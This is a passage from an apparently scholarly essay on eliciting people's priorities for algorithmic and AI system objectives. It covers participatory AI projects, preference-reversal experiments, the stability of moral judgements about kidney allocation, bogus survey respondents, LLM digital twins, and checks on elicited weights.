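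Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager who notices that a search for "30 quart coolers" brings up coolers of other sizes. The model's objective is 3 × clicks + 2 × purchases + 0.2 × purchases of exact matches + 0.3 × purchases of popular items. Suppose that these quantities are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01 for a cooler of the right size, and 0.12, 0.05, 0 and 0.05 for a best-seller of the wrong size. The best-seller ranks higher, with a score of 0.475 against 0.413. Doubling the weight on exact matches to 0.4 would raise the right cooler's score only to 0.423, and the manager might conclude that the engineers had ignored him. The right cooler ranks higher, by 0.478 to 0.475, if the weight is 1.5, which is the first value the engineer tries in the example.

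That weight would also affect every other search, including those where shoppers don't care about an exact match. So the engineer in the example adds a separate term that applies only to searches that mention a quantity. The manager's complaint was about one search, and he couldn't have known that the repair needed a new term as well as a new weight.

The researchers built a tool that displays the objectives and weights and shows how rankings change as users adjust them. Twelve practitioners who tried it explored more options and became more aware of the trade-offs. The tool is for employees, however, and doesn't give customers the same control. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) cites research on fairness in industry in which practitioners had little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even if they thought it worthwhile, and little guidance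 on turning stakeholders' interests into objectives.

The comparison questions in Pittsburgh avoid much of this problem because participants don't have to express their wishes as formulas. But that algorithm had eight factors, and Lee and colleagues say that models with hundreds of factors would need new techniques.

### What participants may change

To find out how much power participants usually have, Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 published AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved.

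| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants shape the user interface | 80 |
| Elicited preferences or values, e.g. by survey or interview | 68 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let participants shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the model, features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
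| Let participants rule out AI | 0 |

At most eight projects let participants influence the objective, because that row also includes projects where participants influenced only the features or the thresholds. In 74 projects the project leaders decided who took part, sometimes by asking whoever was easy to reach. Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences, 57 met the participants only once. A single meeting shows only what people think that day, and in Pittsburgh it would have missed the volunteer's change of mind about size.

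The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the projects. They included only papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would have missed any project in which participants talked the designers out of building one.

The interviewees mostly wanted to give people more power and blamed their circumstances for falling short. In companies, senior management set the targets, and participation had to fit them. Academics had to publish quickly, win grants and fit projects into a semester. One interviewee was rather jaded about whether companies would ever change a product's direction because of what participants wanted. Another had participants train models to make decisions for them, because nobody can vote 100 times a day on where to send resources.

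### Refusals in public services

Boston's plan to change school start times shows what can happen when people have no chance to refuse a system during its design. Lee and colleagues recount that policymakers and developers built scheduling software to reduce racial disparities but did not consider other things that mattered to the people affected. The community objected, and the city never adopted the schedule.

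Residents could in effect veto the software, but only after the work was done. The city lost a considerable benefit when it gave up the software, since reducing racial disparities was a reasonable goal. A refusal is also hard to learn from. It shows that people won't accept a particular schedule, but not whether they would accept one with a missing goal added or would oppose any schedule produced by an algorithm. Designers would need to ask residents about this before building the software, and allow "no software" as an answer.

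Some of the people most affected can't refuse at all. An academic who had worked on a social welfare project told Delgado and colleagues that children were stakeholders but had no say, because the law doesn't let them make such decisions. The academic said that such a project has to satisfy agencies, the state department, courts, judges, attorneys and IT contractors. Any of these could probably stop a tool more easily than a family could.

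### Unpaid work and cover

Critics of participatory AI object that "participation" can describe very different things. According to Delgado and colleagues, Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or rate a chatbot's answers participate in the first sense, and a company could advertise this as participation even though the raters decide nothing. Delgado and colleagues cite Sloane's paper, among others, for the complaint that designers often extract people's input for goals those people did not set and may not share. Birhane and colleagues add that there are no agreed minimum standards for judging the quality of a participatory process. Without them, an organisation can make its decisions, then hold a workshop and present the result as the community's choice.

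Even well-meant projects pay participants little. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour, which according to Dai is the most that academic studies typically pay. They offered it because participants were also providing research data in interviews. Luo and colleagues gave each participant a $20 voucher for a session of about 95 minutes, or roughly $12.60 an hour.

Several of the practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that a little participation is better than none. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that getting closer to what people want is still a gain, and thought full participation was impossible because people have their own lives. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young argues, more ambitiously, that input from affected communities directs technology towards problems people actually have instead of ones imposed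 from above.

The practitioners are right if the two hours can change something, such as a weight or a missing goal. If everything is already settled, two hours may be worse than no consultation, because the organisation can answer later objections by saying it consulted people. Participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to which has happened. Everyone in Pittsburgh said the process made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust, but a company that consulted people only to deflect criticism would want the same response.

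Lee and colleagues showed participants the average priorities of each group, which such a company would probably avoid doing. One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still thought the algorithm was fair because everybody had helped to build it, but she trusted the organisation less.

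## Tests of whether stated priorities are reliable

One volunteer in Pittsburgh decided, while writing a scoring rule, that an organisation's size shouldn't matter. Writing the rule may have brought out a view the volunteer already held, or the volunteer may have had no view until the researchers asked for one. If people make up their answers on the spot, an objective built from them will reflect the questionnaire as much as the people.

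### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Economic theory traditionally assumes that people have a settled ranking of their options and that any fair question will reveal it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets win about $3.95 on average. The participants, 173 male students, said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

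Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it than for the long shot. Yet 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The researchers repeated the experiment with buying prices and with real money, and then, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), with customers at a Las Vegas casino.

| Participants | Question about price | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
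|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary money | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary money | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino customers, real money | Selling | 81% | 10% |

The reversals ran mostly one way, but carelessness would produce mistakes in both directions about equally often. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough for the odds, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. One student chose a safe bet over a long shot three times and priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He told Lichtenstein he was satisfied with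 his bids and choices.

Results like these led to the constructed-preference view, which holds that people often have no ready answer and form one when asked, in a way that depends on the question. It was the main theme of the 1989 research report *Decision under Conflict*. On this view, a clinic that asks patients "how many days would you wait for a longer appointment?" may get different weights for waiting time and appointment length than if it asked the same patients to choose between pairs of appointments. Lichtenstein and Slovic suspect that people pay too much attention to whatever is measured in the same units as the answer, which here would be the wait in days.

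The experiments don't show that people make up all their preferences, because the two bets in each pair were worth the same, so neither was obviously better. Hardly anybody would sell a good bet for less than a terrible one.

### The same kidney patients, twenty times

When Freedman and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, they assumed that the answer would be the same the next day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption. In the larger of its two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and compared 60 pairs of fictional patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

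Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants agreed on them at least 99% of the time. The other three were hard. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. Participants chose patient A 53% of the time.

The researchers measured stability as how often each person gave their own more common answer. It averaged 99% or more for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the hard ones, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score about 59% over 20 attempts, because one side usually comes up more often. On the hard pairs, people were about a third of the way from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

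The best explanation for the changed answers was that some pairs were close calls. The researchers fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people changed their minds more when the two patients had similar scores under those weights. The correlation was 0.43, so close calls account for less than a fifth of the variation in stability. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because on the hard pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because one easy pair differed in as many ways as the hard ones.

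Close calls are the most informative questions in preference elicitation, but they are also where people's answers are least stable. Shi and Knox's procedure, for example, steers people towards these cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. These figures probably understate how much people agree with themselves, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and are therefore less noisy. On the same measure, a simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly scored only 89%.

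A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. The 404 people it analysed completed three to five sessions each and departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained on the least stable people's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than models of the most stable people. The errors for the least stable group also tended to increase as time passed after training.

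Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' details in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the public to explain their decisions about kidney patients. Many of the explanations don't fit the weighted sum that elicitation studies usually assume. Half the participants used thresholds or treated an attribute in some other non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others cared about time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because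 they had been told that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A weighted sum would instead count the step from one year to three the same as the step from five to seven.

Participants also let one attribute change the importance of another, for example by counting dependants only if the patient was young enough to have small children. Some would use an attribute they thought unfair, such as obesity, only to break a tie. A designer can fix many of these faults in the formula, for example by adding a term for "has waited at least five years". It's harder to know which terms to add for whom, since the thresholds differed between participants.

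Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgements. Most said that assigning weights to attributes was close to how they decided, but they could only rank the weights or describe them roughly. A study that reports a weight of 0.37 is therefore more precise than most participants could be.

### Errors that come from the question

The way a question describes the options can change the answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, analysed classic experiments on a sample of about 2,000 Americans. Changing the framing of a question, for instance from lives saved to lives lost, moved the answers by 0.76 standard deviations. Anchoring, where people see an irrelevant number before giving one of their own, moved them by 0.93. The gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to get it was 1.68 standard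 deviations. Researchers designed these experiments to produce large effects, so an ordinary questionnaire should distort answers less. But no wording is neutral, and somebody has to decide whether a question about organ allocation will mention survival or deaths.

The order of questions and options also affects people's answers. Shuffling the order, as Boerstler and colleagues did, keeps it from biasing all the answers in the same direction, though it doesn't remove the effect from any one answer.

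When people state weights directly, they may ignore how much each goal varies across the options. Suppose a patient divides 100 points between explanation and waiting time and gives waiting 40. If the survey covers waits that differ by up to 10 days, each day is worth 4 points. If another version covers up to 20 days and she still gives waiting 40, each day is worth 2 points, although nothing about her has changed. A clinic can test for this by giving two random halves of its patients different ranges. The half with the wider range should give waiting clearly more points. If it doesn't, the clinic has measured a general feeling that waiting is bad.

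A common worry is that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake. The casino experiment offers some reassurance that hypothetical questions aren't the main problem, since preference reversals were about as common there as among students playing with imaginary money. However, most of the games used five-cent chips, and no experiment can have survey participants decide who gets a real kidney. Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors' or patients' answers might be unstable in different ways.

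People also give answers that make them look good, especially to an interviewer. How much this matters depends on the system. If someone tells a film service that she loves documentaries and then never watches one, her answer was a poor guide to what to recommend. If she tells a committee that allocates kidneys that wealth shouldn't count, the answer she is willing to defend in public may be the right one to use, even if she would be tempted to bend the rule for her brother.

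### Respondents who aren't answering

All of this assumes a real person read the question. Many elicitation studies recruit through online opt-in panels, whose members sign up rather than being chosen at random. For a 2026 report, Pew Research Center ran three separate checks on 11,114 respondents from an opt-in source who said they were American adults.

| Check | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 82% |
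| Automated screening before the survey | 5,745 | 52% |
| Match with a voter file | 3,977 | 36% |

Some real people fail to match a voter file because they have moved house or never registered. But the gap between the first two rows suggests that trap questions, the usual check in academic studies, let through many people whom stricter screening would reject. When Pew asked what politicians should know about respondents' own lives, some replied "Excellent quality", as if reviewing a product, and others pasted in text that an AI system had probably written.

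The damage done by bogus respondents depends on the type of question. If a fifth of respondents are bogus and choose at random between two patients, and 80% of real respondents prefer patient A, the survey will show 74% support for A. All the weights shrink, but their proportions change little, so the objective hardly changes. If the same fifth answer "yes" to everything, a schedule that half of real patients approve of will appear to have 60% support. Pairwise comparisons with shuffled positions are safer, because someone who always clicks on the left doesn't consistently favor either option.

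Bogus respondents distort the results most for small groups. If 2% of the 800 real respondents in a survey of 1,000 were on dialysis, and half of the 200 bogus ones ticked that box, only 16 of the 116 apparent dialysis patients would be genuine. Giving that group's answers more weight would mostly amplify the bogus ones, so a designer would do better to recruit dialysis patients through a clinic.

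### Asking a language model instead

Surveying people is slow and expensive, and some responses are fake, so some companies sell simulated respondents. A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes.

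| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Random numbers score 0.629 on this measure, which makes the twins' respectable-looking accuracy less impressive. Adding the 500 answers to demographics such as age, sex and party improved accuracy by almost nothing. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people score higher than others, and they do this only weakly. An earlier study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person, so a model could do well by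 knowing which answers are popular with everybody.

The twins also varied less than people did, relied on stereotypes and were too rational. Their average answer was wrong by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking about ten people.

Wang and colleagues asked how many human respondents twins could replace. In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect quite well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but within each version of the question, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Even in the best case, adding unlimited twins would have helped about as much as adding 7% more human respondents. Newer models and richer information improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

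*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) is more encouraging. Its system selects the parts of a survey history that matter for a task. It could predict choices about prices for people and products it had not seen, but the evidence doesn't cover other kinds of question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that their answers mostly stayed close to what people in general would say, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

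Elicitation is mainly useful for finding what designers don't already know, including how people disagree, and simulated respondents are weakest at this. They might help a designer test a questionnaire for confusing wording before real people see it. Pew uses AI to sort written answers into categories, but says it does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

### Preferences without reasons

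Some critics would reject preferences as a target even if people's answers never changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the "thick" content of human values, meaning the reasons and concepts, such as cruelty or dignity, that make people want one thing over another. They also point out that some values may be incommensurable, with no common scale for trading them off.

The kidney interviews illustrate the first problem. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups might answer every survey question the same way, and so have the same weight on drinking. If a new drug protected transplanted kidneys from alcohol, only the first group's reason would disappear, and the weight wouldn't show which people would then want a different policy.

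Some of the instability in stated priorities might arise because people can't compare the options. A person who changes her answer about which of two patients should get priority may be indifferent between them, or may be unable to compare them. One way to tell is to ask again with one patient's prospects slightly improved, say by six months of life. If she was indifferent, she should now choose that patient. If she still can't decide, there may be no exact weight for her to report.

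The usual reply to this objection is that some weights get set in any case, since a hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose between them. A committee that refuses to put a number on waiting time still gives it some weight through its choices, so it has to decide whether to ask the people affected. I think this reply greatly weakens the objection for scarce organs and the order of posts in a feed. It also applies to the standards for social roles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer, since a clinic that follows the standards of a good doctor still has to decide how long appointments should be.

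But the reply shows only that designers should ask, not that they should put the answers straight into a sum. Some answers are better expressed as prohibitions, such as never using race, and others as reasons that a committee should revisit when circumstances change.

### Safeguards

Repeating some questions on different days is the simplest check for random error. Boerstler and colleagues recommend it for serious decisions, and their results suggest saving it for the harder questions, since repeating easy ones would mostly waste people's time. Repetition can also lose participants. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for their larger study answered everything. Nor can it catch a systematic error. The student with the bets was consistent in his choices, and he also put a higher price on the long shot every time. To catch that kind of error, a designer has to ask in two different ways and see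 whether the weights agree.

Designers can check whether the weights predict anything by testing them on held-out questions, which were not used to fit the weights. In the heart study, a person's own weights predicted about three-quarters of the held-out answers, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the same people would have given the same answer again. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, no model can reliably do better than 86%. The held-out questions should also be asked on a later day, because Keswani and colleagues' results suggest that a test in the same session would make models of people with unstable preferences look better than they are.

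There is a good argument for having people deliberate before they answer questions about their priorities, but not much evidence that it helps. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinion about an attribute while explaining it, so a survey would have recorded a first answer that they soon gave up. Most participatory projects meet people only once and would have missed such changes if they came later. The field still lacks a trial that randomly assigns half of the participants to discuss the problem first, then asks everybody the same questions twice, a week apart. If discussion helps people work out what they think, the answers of those who discussed the problem should be more stable. Stability alone wouldn't prove that their answers were better, because a persuasive moderator could also produce it.

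The evidence better supports using a range of weights than a single one. Dai advises against reading more than one significant figure into poll results, and the interviews suggest that people's sense of their weights is no more precise than that. A designer can run the system with weights from both ends of the range and see whether the decision changes. For the clinic patient whose weight on explanation was between 0.6 and 0.8, the talkative schedule beats the packed one throughout that range, so the clinic can choose between them without asking more questions.

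The exact weights also made little difference to the kidney matches or to the heart policy's advantage over the current one. In the lung score, however, a small change in the weight on distance can reverse the order of two patients. Repeated questions, longer discussion and the time of the people most affected are best used on weights like that one.
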